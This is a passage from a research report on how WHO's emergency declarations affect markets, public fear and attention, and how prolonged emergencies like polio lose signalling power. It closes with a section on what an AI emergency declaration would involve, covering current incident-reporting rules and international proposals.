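| 16 March | Markets reopen after the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates to nearly zero on Sunday 15 March | −12.0% |

The S&P 500 had already fallen 15% from its February record when Tedros announced the pandemic. It fell more on the day of the oil shock than on the day of his announcement. On 12 March, the day after the announcement, it fell almost twice as much as it had the day before, but investors were also responding to the travel ban, a surprise with direct consequences for airlines and hotels. They learned little from the pandemic announcement that they could not already see in the case counts.

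Time zones make the daily figures even harder to interpret. Tedros spoke near the end of the European trading day, when Asian markets had closed, and Trump announced the ban before either region had completed another day's trading. A study of daily prices in Tokyo or Frankfurt therefore cannot separate the two announcements, however carefully it estimates the expected return. Longer windows include even more events that could have moved prices. A window of 60 trading days from 11 March would include the bottom of the crash, on 23 March, and a large part of the recovery.

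Researchers can attribute the same fall in prices to different announcements, depending on which one they choose as the event. In a master's thesis, Fagerholm used Trump's national emergency declaration of 13 March, with a window from ten days before it to ten days after, which also includes WHO's pandemic announcement. On 13 March, the average abnormal return was −1.6% for American transportation companies, while technology companies showed no effect. Yet the market as a whole had one of its best days in years. Investors may have welcomed the federal money that the emergency released, or prices may have rebounded from the previous day's collapse.

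Newspapers from the time do not single out WHO either. Davis and colleagues report that the American press attributed 24 of the 27 daily moves of more than 2.5% between 24 February and 30 April to COVID-19 and the policy response. This finding confirms that the pandemic dominated the market, but the category includes new cases, lockdowns, stimulus plans and central bank decisions, so it cannot isolate the effect of how WHO or anyone else described the pandemic.

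The size of the fall also does not measure economic harm. *Event Studies*, a textbook chapter, warns that abnormal returns can show how prices reacted without measuring a change in value. Davis and colleagues found that the crash of 2020 was many times larger than a standard model of share prices would imply. They suggest that the rebound from late March partly corrected an overreaction. By 22 July, the American market had recovered 95% of its losses, although the pandemic was far from over.

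### Measuring reactions within the hour

Minute-by-minute prices offer a better chance of isolating an announcement's effect. Arteaga-Garavito, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *When the markets get CO.V.I.D*, collected more than 15,800 official announcements about COVID-19 in 21 countries between January 2020 and February 2022. They compared share prices in the 60 minutes before and after each one. On average, shares rose after an announcement, especially in emerging economies.

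Their explanation is that investors dislike uncertainty and pay less for shares while it lasts. In simplified form:

share price = expected payout − discount for uncertainty

Suppose investors expect a payout of $100 from a share but will pay only $96 because the outlook is unclear. An announcement that clarifies the outlook enough to halve this discount raises the price to $98, even if the expected payout stays the same. Some announcements bring worse news than investors expected and others better, but if investors' expectations are unbiased, these surprises should roughly cancel out over thousands of cases. Prices still rise on average because the announcements reduce uncertainty.

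A declaration might have the same calming effect if investors had been waiting anxiously for a decision. But many of the announcements in this study were routine, including 90% of Argentina's, which came at a regular time each day and often reported case numbers. An emergency declaration is rarer and more alarming, and may leave investors less certain about what governments will do next. Researchers could test this by applying the same hourly method to the afternoon of 11 March 2020, when American markets were open as Tedros spoke, hours before Trump announced his travel ban.

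## Do declarations frighten the public?

Investors have mostly ignored WHO's declarations, and there is little evidence that the public panics either. Declarations do attract attention. Online searches for mpox jumped around the time WHO declared it an emergency in July 2022, then faded over about two months. But in the Netherlands, people were less worried about H1N1 influenza just after WHO called it a pandemic in June 2009 than six weeks earlier. Outbreaks can lead to hoarding and hostility toward groups associated with the disease, but the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of a declaration.

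News reports use the word "panic" for at least four things: paying attention to a disease (for example, by looking it up), worrying about it, avoiding places or buying up supplies, and shunning or attacking people associated with it. One of these can increase without the others, since someone who searches for "Ebola" could be afraid, curious or doing schoolwork.

### Attention

Du, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in Online Search Activity and the Correlation with Daily New Cases*, tested whether a WHO declaration draws attention. They analyzed Google searches for "monkeypox", as mpox was then called, from 1 May to 9 October 2022. Google scales this data so that the busiest day scores 100. The researchers fitted one line to the days before the declaration of 23 July and another to the days after it, then measured the gap between the lines at that date. Searches worldwide jumped by about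 43 points (not 43%, as the study reports), then fell by 0.8 points a day. At that rate, the increase would have disappeared in about eight weeks.

The study probably overstates WHO's influence. Global searches reached their summer peak on 4 August, 12 days after WHO's declaration and the day the United States declared its own mpox emergency. The model allows for only one break, on 23 July, so the estimated jump may include interest that later news generated. Du and colleagues also write that they adjusted for new cases, but their printed equation has no term for cases.

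Searches jumped in only 62 of the 194 countries and territories. These included 22 of 43 in Europe but 4 of 49 in Africa, where mpox had circulated for decades. Some of the difference may be due to language, because the study counted only searches for the English word and many Africans search in French, Arabic or Portuguese.

In 2009, American searches for "swine flu" rose from almost nothing in mid-April to their peak in the week ending 2 May, according to *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness*. WHO had declared a PHEIC on 25 April, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was also making announcements that week. Searches had dropped off by the end of May. On 11 June, WHO declared H1N1 a pandemic by raising its influenza alert to phase 6, the top level. *Pandemics in the Age of Twitter* found a large peak in tweets about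 H1N1 that day, with a smaller share of jokes and a larger share of frustrated comments.

WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), an expert review of the response to H1N1, mentions that WHO's website received almost two million visits in three hours "at one point" in 2009. The review gives no exact date, so this figure is not evidence of how the public reacted to the declaration.

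The 2014 Ebola declaration attracted less attention than the first case diagnosed in the United States. *Assessing Ebola-related web search behaviour* found that global searches for Ebola peaked with that case, seven weeks after the declaration. In Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, searches spiked around the declaration, then declined. *Fear on the networks* compared 6.4 million tweets with 63 events during the epidemic and found that surges in tweets followed new infections and the virus's arrival in new places.

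Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, estimated how strongly television drove American interest in Ebola. For the six weeks to 31 October 2014, they counted each day's Ebola videos from Fox News and MSNBC, along with Google searches and a sample of tweets. The United States had only four confirmed cases by then, so almost none of the searches came from people with the disease.

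The researchers treated interest in Ebola as an infection that people catch from news videos and recover from by searching. In simplified form:

new searches per day = β × videos that day × share of people still susceptible

Here β is the number of searches one video would inspire if everyone were susceptible. They estimated that at first 12% of Americans, or about 38 million people, were susceptible and each video inspired about 22,000 searches for "Ebola". As people searched and lost interest, new videos had less effect. Americans made about 26 million searches in the six weeks, which would leave a third of the susceptible group and only about 7,000 searches per video. When fitted to the first half of the data, the model explained 74% of the variation in searches for "Ebola symptoms" in the second half, compared with 50% for a model without this loss of interest.

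These figures do not show what would happen if a network broadcast one more video, because the two networks represent all news coverage and an event such as a nurse's infection would lead to both videos and searches on the same day. Most of the searches don't look like panic. Americans searched for "Do I have Ebola" about 22,200 times, or once for every 1,200 searches for "Ebola". The study period began six weeks after WHO's declaration, so the study is evidence about news coverage of an outbreak rather than about a declaration.

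*The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States* (Tizzoni, Panisson and colleagues, 2020) covers a period that includes a declaration, comparing American visits to 128 Wikipedia pages about Zika in 2016 with news coverage and reported cases. Visits peaked in early February, when WHO and the CDC both raised the alarm, and again in August, during the Rio Olympics. Over the year, visits closely followed television coverage (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match) but had no significant relationship with the number of cases (−0.15). Cases peaked around the end of August, but visits stayed below their February level.

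Interest rose and fell almost simultaneously across all 50 states, although the mosquitoes that spread Zika mainly threatened the South. National news therefore seems to have mattered more than local danger. But the researchers could not establish whether coverage drove readers' interest or interest drove coverage, and the WHO and CDC alerts came too close together to separate their effects. Frightening news also preceded the declaration, since newspapers had discussed possible brain damage in infants as early as December 2015, according to *Self-regulation of emotional responses to Zika*.

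There seems to be no comparable search study yet for the 2024 mpox declaration or the 2026 Ebola declaration. In a July 2026 poll by KFF (2026), an American health policy research organization, much of the public had not yet formed an opinion on the US government's response to Ebola in the DRC, ten weeks after the declaration. This does not suggest widespread alarm, although people can fear a disease without having a view on the government's response.

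### Worry

PBS (2009) reported that several governments urged WHO in May 2009 not to declare a pandemic because they feared social and economic turmoil. When WHO declared one on 11 June, PBS predicted in the same report that the announcement would "almost certainly spark panic" in some countries.

Surveys in the Netherlands partly test this prediction. *Perceived risk, anxiety, and behavioural responses of the general public* (Bults, Beaujean and colleagues, 2011) reports surveys of 456 members of an online panel in early May 2009, another 478 in mid-June, and all 934 again in August.

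| Share of respondents who | 30 April–4 May | 15–19 June | 11–20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were worried about the new flu | 36% | 19% | 14–16% |
| Were scared of it | 16% | 8% | 4–6% |
| Thought they were likely to catch it within a year | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Had taken at least one precaution | 11% | 14% | 38–40% |
| Considered government information reliable | 62% | 53% | 45–48% |

The August ranges cover the two groups of respondents. Worry had almost halved by the week after WHO's pandemic announcement, probably because people had learned that most cases were mild. This is good evidence against lasting alarm, at least in one rich country, but it does not rule out a short-lived increase. Nobody surveyed the panel in early June, so worry could have fallen to 15%, for example, and then risen to 19%.

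The effect of the PHEIC of 25 April is even harder to judge from the surveys. The first survey began five days later, on the day the Netherlands confirmed its first case, so there is no baseline from before the declaration. The 36% who were worried could have been reacting to the declaration, the Dutch case or the deaths in Mexico.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of COVID-19 Epidemic Declaration on Psychological Consequences*, examined the Chinese government's decision on 20 January 2020 to classify COVID-19 as a "B type" infectious disease. WHO declared a PHEIC ten days later, so despite its title the study is not evidence about WHO's declaration. They compared posts by 17,865 active users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, in the week before 20 January and the week starting on that date. They counted words in psychological categories and used machine-learning models to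 estimate each user's state of mind.

Words about health became almost twice as common, while words expressing anxiety rose by a third from a very low level. The average estimated anxiety score rose from 11.7 to 12.8, about a quarter of the standard deviation between users. Life satisfaction fell from 14.33 to 14.24, a change that was statistically significant only because the sample was so large. So people were thinking much more about health but were only slightly more anxious.

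Even these small changes may have had little to do with the official classification. The government confirmed that the virus could pass between people the same day, and Wuhan's lockdown began on 23 January. *Examining the Impact of COVID-19 Lockdown in Wuhan and Lombardy* found that Weibo users in Wuhan paid more attention to religion and emotions after the lockdown. Chinese New Year fell on 25 January, which may explain why Li and colleagues also found more words about family and positive emotions.

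Severe anxiety also seems to have been uncommon in earlier epidemics. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Viral Respiratory Epidemics* found that levels were generally low among the public, and in one British survey it covered, 2.1% of people were highly anxious about H1N1. One study in the review found less anxiety among people who had read government information about the epidemic. This may be because calmer people are more willing to read it, but the result gives some support to WHO's practice of issuing advice with a declaration.

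### Avoidance and hoarding

Few Dutch people planned anything drastic in the week after the 2009 pandemic announcement. Only 3% agreed that they would stock up and stay indoors, and 2% that they would move somewhere without influenza. About 3% had avoided crowded places and 1% had bought a face mask. An international announcement doesn't necessarily lead to hoarding, though people might have answered differently if the disease had been deadlier.

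During COVID-19, shoppers in many countries bought up masks, toilet paper and food. In Europe and North America, the worst shortages came in March 2020, more than a month after the PHEIC but around the time of WHO's pandemic announcement. Governments were closing schools and preparing lockdowns in the same weeks, which gave families good reason to buy extra food, so the timing is weak evidence that WHO's announcements caused the shortages.

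People can also hoard without fearing the disease. Someone who expects other shoppers to buy all the toilet paper has a reason to buy some first, even if they think the others are being foolish. A declaration could encourage this by creating common knowledge, just as it might encourage donors to act together. Researchers could test this idea with daily sales data from before and after a declaration, but no such study seems to exist.

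Avoidance clearly does not depend on a declaration, as South Korea's loss of tourists during MERS showed.

### Stigma

The evidence on stigma is more limited, and none of it compares hostility before and after a declaration. In July 2026, allAfrica reported that health workers in Uganda were helping families deal with stigma, fear and misinformation about Ebola. People of East Asian descent reported insults and attacks in many countries during COVID-19. Mpox carried a similar risk of stigma for gay and bisexual men because men who have sex with men made up about 80% of patients in 2022, according to an estimate from an analysis that Du and colleagues cite.

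A declaration could worsen stigma by leading millions of people to associate an unfamiliar disease with a particular group. It could also reduce stigma if health officials use the publicity to warn against blaming that group. A disease's name may affect stigma more than its legal status as an emergency. WHO began replacing "monkeypox" with "mpox" in November 2022, four months after it declared the outbreak an emergency, because of racist and stigmatizing language associated with the old name.

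People can also turn hostile toward those fighting an outbreak. In May 2026, an angry crowd burned down an Ebola treatment tent in Mongbwalu, in Ituri province. International responders reacted by doing more to educate people and correct misinformation. In an essay carried by allAfrica (2026), the physician Sriram Shamasunder disputes the assumption that people resist because they do not understand Ebola. Shamasunder points to a colonial history in which health programs kept people fit enough for others to extract their resources, and argues that responders must listen and convince communities that they mean well. If Shamasunder is right, the attack was not panic about the virus, and a more carefully worded declaration would not have prevented it.

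In *Whose fears count?*, Grais (2026) argues that responses to outbreaks increasingly depend on whose fears decision-makers put first. The 2026 Ebola response fits this description. The fears of voters in distant countries led to travel bans, while responders treated the fears of people in Mongbwalu as a problem of education.

### Is mass panic a myth?

Sociologists who study disasters have argued for decades that mass panic is rare and that officials overestimate it. They usually define panic narrowly, for example as fleeing without regard for others or for whether flight will help. After fires, earthquakes and bombings, survivors more often help each other. Officials who expect panic may withhold information that people could use.

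Much of this research concerns sudden, local disasters, so it may not apply fully to epidemics. Earthquake survivors can help a stranger without making their own situation much worse, but in an epidemic the stranger may be infectious. The danger can also last for months, which leaves more time for suspicion and hoarding.

Peter Sandman, an American risk-communication consultant, expected no panic in 2009. On the day of the announcement, he predicted in *Reactions to the WHO's Phase 6 Declaration* (Sandman, 2009) that some people would go through an "adjustment reaction", in which they would be overanxious and take unnecessary precautions for a while, then settle into a new normal. He saw this as a useful rehearsal for a worse crisis. He considered complacency the bigger danger, because people could conclude from a mild pandemic that pandemics are nothing to fear.

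The Dutch surveys support this view better than they support the prediction of panic. The share who thought the media and government were exaggerating the threat rose from 35% in June to about 57% in August. It is hard to say how much the announcement contributed, because the virus's mildness would have made many people skeptical anyway. Sandman's idea of an adjustment reaction is hard to disprove, since almost any brief fear would fit it.

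Part of the dispute is about what "panic" means. Shoppers who queue and pay for too much toilet paper are not panicking in the sociologists' sense, but they still leave less for people who could not shop early. Harassment also harms its victims whether or not anyone panics. Declarations may therefore do harm even though mass panic is rare, but its rarity weakens the case for delaying one to keep the public calm.

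### Does fear help, and how long does it last?

Anxious people often take more precautions. The systematic review describes studies from the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Singapore that found this pattern, and one study that found the opposite. In Hong Kong, the odds of taking protective measures were more than twice as high among highly anxious people. Bults and colleagues also found that anxiety and precautions went together. These findings don't prove that fear caused the precautions, because cautious people may be more prone to both.

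A theory that Bults and colleagues used to design their survey predicts that fear will lead people to protect themselves only if they also believe that a precaution works and that they can take it. A declaration that raises alarm without offering practical advice could therefore frighten people without making them safer.

The Dutch surveys suggest that fear is not essential for people to take precautions. Between June and August 2009, worry fell slightly while the share of people taking precautions more than doubled, mostly through better hygiene. Confirmed Dutch cases rose from 60 to 1,021 over the same period, and three times as many people thought they were likely to catch the virus. People seem to have responded to the higher risk of infection, even though they now considered the virus less serious.

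Public attention may also change how professionals behave. Tizzoni and colleagues cite a study of MERS in which hospitals isolated patients sooner after admission when public attention was higher. This is only a correlation, and doctors may have become faster because they had seen more cases.

Any benefit that depends on attention is likely to be brief. Among the Twitter users Towers and colleagues studied, an average of three days passed between a person's first and last tweet about Ebola. News coverage of Zika influenced Wikipedia visits for about two weeks. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that activity on Reddit and Wikipedia peaked early and then fell sharply in all four countries it covered, although cases and news coverage remained high. Attention peaked before cases did, so many people had stopped looking for information when their risk of infection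 was greatest.

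## Does the signal weaken when an emergency lasts for years?

People probably learn less from an emergency declaration the longer it lasts, but there is little evidence that a long emergency weakens the signal from the next declaration. WHO's polio emergency has been in force for more than twelve years. Reported cases of wild polio fell to single figures in 2021 and rose to 99 in 2024, so people can infer almost nothing about the current danger from the fact that the emergency continues. The emergency still supports vaccination rules for travelers, which can work even if the public has forgotten about it. When WHO declared the Ebola emergency of 2026, donors and governments reacted strongly, although at least one international emergency had been in force every day since May 2014.

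### Forty-five meetings on polio

WHO's members resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. By 2014 wild poliovirus was endemic only in Afghanistan, Nigeria and Pakistan, but travelers kept carrying it elsewhere. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025) describes five long-distance importations in 2013 and 2014, including one from Pakistan to Syria and one from Equatorial Guinea to Brazil. Importation accounted for 256 of the 416 polio cases reported in 2013, according to *Potential for international spread of wild poliovirus via travelers* (Wilder-Smith, Leong and colleagues, 2015).

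WHO declared the international spread of polio a PHEIC on 5 May 2014. *Achieving the end game*, a paper on polio in Pakistan, describes the main aims as rallying political support and activating WHO's temporary recommendations. Those recommendations lapse after three months, so the committee has to keep meeting to renew them. It met for the 45th time on 14 May 2026 (WHO, *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), and the Director-General extended the recommendations with effect from that month (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, *Public Health Emergency Status*). WHO did not announce the result until 25 August (The Kabul Tribune, *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*), more than three months after the meeting.

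No other emergency has lasted nearly as long as the one for polio. The seven that WHO has ended lasted between nine and 39 months, with a median of about 13.

The committee has found reasons to extend the polio emergency both when cases were few and when the risk of spread was high. In November 2018, it worried that low case numbers would make the world complacent and that ending the emergency would add to the complacency (WHO, *Statement of the Nineteenth IHR Emergency Committee*). In June 2020, it judged the risk of international spread to be the highest since 2014 (WHO, *Statement of the twenty-fifth polio IHR Emergency Committee*). By its thirtieth meeting in late 2021, cases had almost vanished, and the committee was "heartened by the apparent progress" but still saw significant risks (WHO, *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*).

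The emergency has also expanded beyond the original threat to include vaccine-derived polioviruses, which the committee has considered since 2015. These descend from the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine and can regain the ability to paralyze people if they circulate for long where few children are immune. WHO hopes to stop endemic wild polio in 2026 but does not expect to stop outbreaks of the main vaccine-derived type until 2028. In 2023, it aimed to do both by the end of that year.

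### Can an event be extraordinary for twelve years?

The IHR define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event, and critics object that nothing can stay extraordinary for as long as the polio emergency has lasted. WHO committees have reasoned the same way about other diseases, ending the H1N1 emergency because it was no longer an extraordinary event and the COVID-19 emergency partly because the disease was no longer "unusual or unexpected", as *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* points out. Polio was already expected in Pakistan when its emergency was declared in 2014.

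The polio committee conceded in 2018 that the prolonged polio PHEIC was "an exceptional use of the IHR", and accepted that there was a legitimate debate about whether keeping a PHEIC in place for so long weakens the tool for other emergencies. But it argued that eradication is a special case, because the presence of the virus in a country calls for emergency measures, however few people it paralyzes. This is a good argument for continuing to vaccinate urgently but a weaker one for keeping the PHEIC, since the IHR also allow standing recommendations, longer-term advice that does not require an emergency.

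The committee has known about this option for years. WHO's *Statement of the thirty-third polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2022) mentions the importance of exploring alternatives. In August 2023 the committee discussed standing recommendations specifically, according to CGTN's *WHO* (2023). It decided it was too early for them and that ending the PHEIC might send "the wrong message", as it had worried five years earlier. That month, WHO issued standing recommendations for COVID-19 and mpox, whose emergencies it had ended in May. In March 2024 the polio committee was still stressing the need to explore alternatives, according to *Public health round-up*, a news column in WHO's journal.

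### What the polio emergency still does

The strongest practical defense of the polio emergency is that it keeps vaccination rules for travelers in place. WHO asks countries with wild polio to make sure that residents, and visitors who stay longer than four weeks, receive a dose between four weeks and 12 months before they travel abroad. It also asks these countries to stop residents from leaving without proof of vaccination, although it has mostly opposed travel restrictions in other emergencies.

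The committee said in 2018 that there was "sound evidence" that its recommendations had reduced the risk of international spread, and cited two studies. One, by Wilder-Smith and colleagues, estimates how many infections travelers exported, not whether the recommendations reduced that number. They assumed 200 infections without symptoms for every reported case, calculated how common infection was in each country and multiplied that by the number of travelers. They estimated 665 exported infections in 2014, 521 of them from Pakistan.

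Even as a measure of the problem, this total of 521 looks too high. The method described in the paper applies the infection rate among susceptible people only to non-immune travelers, but 521 matches a calculation using all 4.7 million travelers from Pakistan. Using only the 28% who were unvaccinated gives about 146. The committee's other source was a model of the costs and benefits of vaccinating travelers, not a record of what happened at airports.

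Wild polio's spread after 2014 is somewhat better evidence. The committee noted in 2018 that the virus had not spread beyond Afghanistan and Pakistan for four years. As of October 2025, the most recent exports from the two countries that Wassilak and colleagues list are a detection in Iranian sewage in 2019 and outbreaks in Malawi and Mozambique in 2021–2022. That is much less international spread than in 2013–2014. But Pakistan also had far fewer cases after 2014, so fewer infected people would have traveled even without the rules.

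Vaccine-derived polio offers a rough comparison. For the most common kind, type 2, WHO asked countries only to encourage travelers to get vaccinated, and the virus spread widely. The committee listed five infected countries in November 2018 and 28 countries and territories in October 2025, including Germany and the United Kingdom, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025). We would expect this if the stricter rules worked, but immunity to type 2 had also been falling since 2016, when countries removed that strain from the routine oral vaccine, and that alone could explain the spread.

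There seems to be no published study of how many travelers were vaccinated because of the rules. Affected states are supposed to report regularly to WHO on how they apply the rules, so some compliance data may exist. Enforcement must be difficult in places, because polio often spreads across land borders. Countries can also impose such rules without a declaration, as India did when it decided to require vaccination for travelers from infected countries without waiting for WHO.

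The other defense is that the emergency keeps politicians and donors interested. In October 2025, the committee praised the direct involvement of Pakistan's prime minister. But Wassilak and colleagues list a loss of urgency and political will among the main obstacles since the acute phase of COVID-19, and call the 2025 funding cuts the most pressing one. The committee had already warned of a funding gap in October 2020, according to WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020). *COVID-19 in comparison with other emerging viral diseases*, a 2021 review of how viruses spread through travel, remarked that polio was still an international emergency "unbeknown to many".

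The emergency declaration has not stopped attention and funding from falling, though both might have fallen faster without it. No study seems to have tracked news coverage or donations closely enough to tell. Even sustained attention would not solve every problem. Afghanistan has had no house-to-house vaccination since October 2024, and in one part of northwestern Pakistan more than 250,000 children are beyond vaccinators' reach, mainly because of insecurity.

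### Why a constant alert carries no news

Signal decay is a warning's loss of power to change behavior as it is prolonged or repeated. Part of it needs no psychology, because it follows from how evidence works. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears an alert should update like this:

odds that danger is rising, after the alert = odds before × (chance of an alert if danger is rising ÷ chance of an alert if danger is falling)

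Suppose you think danger is as likely to be rising as falling. If WHO issues an alert 90% of the time when danger is rising and 30% of the time when it is falling, an alert triples the odds that danger is rising from 1 to 3, and you should now be 75% sure that it is. If the alert is always in force, you learn nothing from it and should stay at 50%. An alert over AI harms that never stop, such as online fraud, would be equally uninformative.

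The polio emergency comes close to this. It was in force throughout the period in the table.

| Year | Wild polio cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 359 | WHO |
| 2017 | 22 | WHO |
| 2019 | 176 | WHO |
| 2021 | 5 | Wassilak and colleagues |
| 2023 | 12 | Wassilak and colleagues |
| 2024 | 99 | Wassilak and colleagues |
| 2025, to 17 September | 28 | WHO |

The figures for 2021, 2023 and 2024 cover only Afghanistan and Pakistan. Fewer than 1% of infections cause paralysis, so case counts also miss most of the virus's spread. Testing of sewage and patients found wild polio in 74 districts of the two countries in 2014, 21 in 2022 and 119 in 2024. Some of the increase since 2014 must come from better detection, because the number of sewage testing sites rose from 42 to 190.

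The resurgence of polio in 2024 warranted an alarm, but WHO had already used its only one, the emergency declaration, ten years earlier. It could only extend the emergency for another three months, as it had when there were five cases. Specialists who read the committee's statements could see that the situation had worsened, but someone who knew only that polio was "still an emergency" could not.

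An extension does carry a little information if WHO might have ended the emergency instead. Suppose listeners see a 10% chance that the danger is over, and believe that WHO would end the emergency half the time if it were over and never if it weren't. An extension lowers their estimate from 10% to about 5%, while an end to the emergency raises it to 100%. Ending a long emergency is therefore much bigger news than continuing it. This helps explain the committee's fear of sending the wrong message, since people could easily take the end of the PHEIC to mean that polio was beaten. It also makes a long emergency hard to end, even for a committee that doubts its value.

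The United States had a similar problem with the color-coded terrorism alert it introduced in 2002. The scale had five levels, but the government never lowered the national alert to either of the bottom two. Officials sometimes raised it, but for most of nine years Americans heard that the risk was "elevated" or worse, with little indication of what to do. The government replaced the scale in 2011 with alerts that have an end date.

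### False alarms and weariness

The polio emergency is not a false alarm, because the virus is real and has repeatedly crossed borders. "Crying wolf" is a common name for this problem, but it doesn't fit, since the boy's first warnings in the fable are false. The distinction matters because a warning that is often false can still be very informative. Suppose a town has a one in 10,000 chance of being hit by a tornado on a summer afternoon, and three out of four tornado warnings are false. A warning then raises the chance to one in four, 2,500 times what it was. A permanent warning would never miss a tornado, but people would learn nothing from it because it would be in force whether or not a tornado was likely.

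False alarms can make people stop trusting whoever issues them. Research on weather warnings partly supports this, although a loss of trust does not always change what people do. The lesson is hard to apply to WHO because a household knows within the hour whether a tornado came, but when an outbreak fades after a declaration, it is hard to tell whether WHO was wrong or the response worked. H1N1 is probably the nearest thing to a perceived false alarm, since most Dutch people surveyed in August 2009 thought the media and government were exaggerating the threat. None of the surveys tested whether this made them ignore WHO's next emergency.

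Weariness is a separate problem, because a person may believe every warning and still be too tired, busy or poor to keep responding. This could happen in a long emergency even if WHO assessed the danger perfectly and adjusted the level of alert to match. It may partly explain why people looked for less information during COVID-19 while cases were still rising, although many of them had already learned what they needed to know.

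### How COVID-19 and mpox ended

The COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years. At its fourteenth meeting, the committee supported keeping it partly to "maintain global attention to COVID-19". But public interest had peaked in the first months of the emergency, and the probability argument suggests that another extension would not have revived it. An extension could still have mattered to governments whose own emergency measures cited WHO's declaration. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, after deaths and hospital admissions had fallen, although the virus was still circulating worldwide.

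WHO ended the first mpox emergency in the same month, after less than ten months. Cases were much lower, and the committee favored managing the disease over the long term. When a new variant spread in Central Africa, WHO declared a second emergency in August 2024. That emergency was still in force after the committee's fourth meeting, when outbreaks affected 25 African countries, according to Medical Brief's *WHO extends mpox emergency after African surge* (2025). WHO ended it in September 2025.

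Mpox shows one advantage of ending an emergency while the disease still exists. Because WHO had ended the first mpox emergency, it could respond to the spread of a new variant in August 2024 by declaring a second one. If the first had still been in force, WHO would have had to announce another extension instead. The drawback is that some people may have relaxed too early in the 15 months between the two, though it isn't clear that an extension would have kept them alert.

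### Has WHO cried wolf too often?

If long or frequent emergencies made people ignore new ones, reactions should shrink with each new declaration. Mpox partly fits this pattern, since new research funding was much lower during the second emergency than after the first. But funders' indifference to African patients would explain the drop at least as well as weariness with emergencies.

The Ebola emergency of 2026 is evidence against a general cry-wolf effect. It was WHO's ninth declaration and came twelve years into the polio emergency, yet governments restricted travel about as quickly as in 2014, and donors made large pledges sooner. Nobody can say how they would have reacted if WHO had declared fewer emergencies before. Ebola is also so deadly and well known that people may be less likely to grow weary of warnings about it than about any other disease, so a milder or less familiar disease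 would be a better test.

A cry-wolf effect is also possible only if people responded to the early warnings. Stock markets did not react consistently even to the first few declarations, so investors' calm in January 2020 need not mean that they had grown tired of WHO's warnings.

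## What would an AI emergency declaration be, and which of these effects would it have?

No international body has the power to declare an AI emergency, so the best guide to the effects of a declaration is the record of health emergencies. Judging by that record, an AI declaration would probably bring in less emergency money than an Ebola declaration does. Governments would restrict models and companies instead of travelers, and share prices would react more. The largest difference is that attackers, developers and governments, unlike a virus, can change their plans in response to an announcement.

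### Nobody can declare one yet

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes the UN's two AI bodies: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives all countries the same evidence. Neither has emergency powers. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists shared safety measures, testing and independent oversight among the framework's elements, but no power to declare an emergency. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry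 the proposal forward.

Existing powers would cover some AI emergencies. If someone used AI to design a pathogen and released it, WHO could declare a PHEIC over the outbreak, because the IHR apply to deliberate outbreaks as well as natural ones. The UN Security Council could call an AI event a threat to international peace, as it did with Ebola in 2014, but the United States and China, the leading countries in AI, could each veto the resolution.

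*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), concludes that no international institution yet looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis. It suggests that it may take a crisis to make governments cooperate, and recommends drafting agreements now that they could adopt quickly when one comes. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes something much stronger than a PHEIC: a multinational body that would watch for danger, raise the alarm and operate a "kill switch" to halt the development of dangerous AI or withdraw models from use. WHO's experience is a poor guide to the effects of such a body's announcements, because WHO can only advise.

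### Reports to regulators

Several governments already require AI companies to report serious incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares their reporting deadlines.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
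| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a similar 24-hour rule for the whole United States, with a government agency that could also coordinate emergency containment.

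These rules require a company to report to a regulator, much as a state must notify WHO of an outbreak within 24 hours. They differ from a PHEIC because nobody has to make a public announcement.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI and describe how to prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from them. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped.

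The nearest thing to an international alert is the Paris Call's promise of "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" (text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that six governments and ten companies signed the declaration on 9 November 2026. Others joined later, and two weeks after the signing French President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. On a cooperation mechanism, the signatories agree only that it is worth exploring whether one would help. Neither the United States nor China is on the list of signatories published with the Dutch government's text. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the document is too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s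 Paris Call*.

### Which incidents would qualify?

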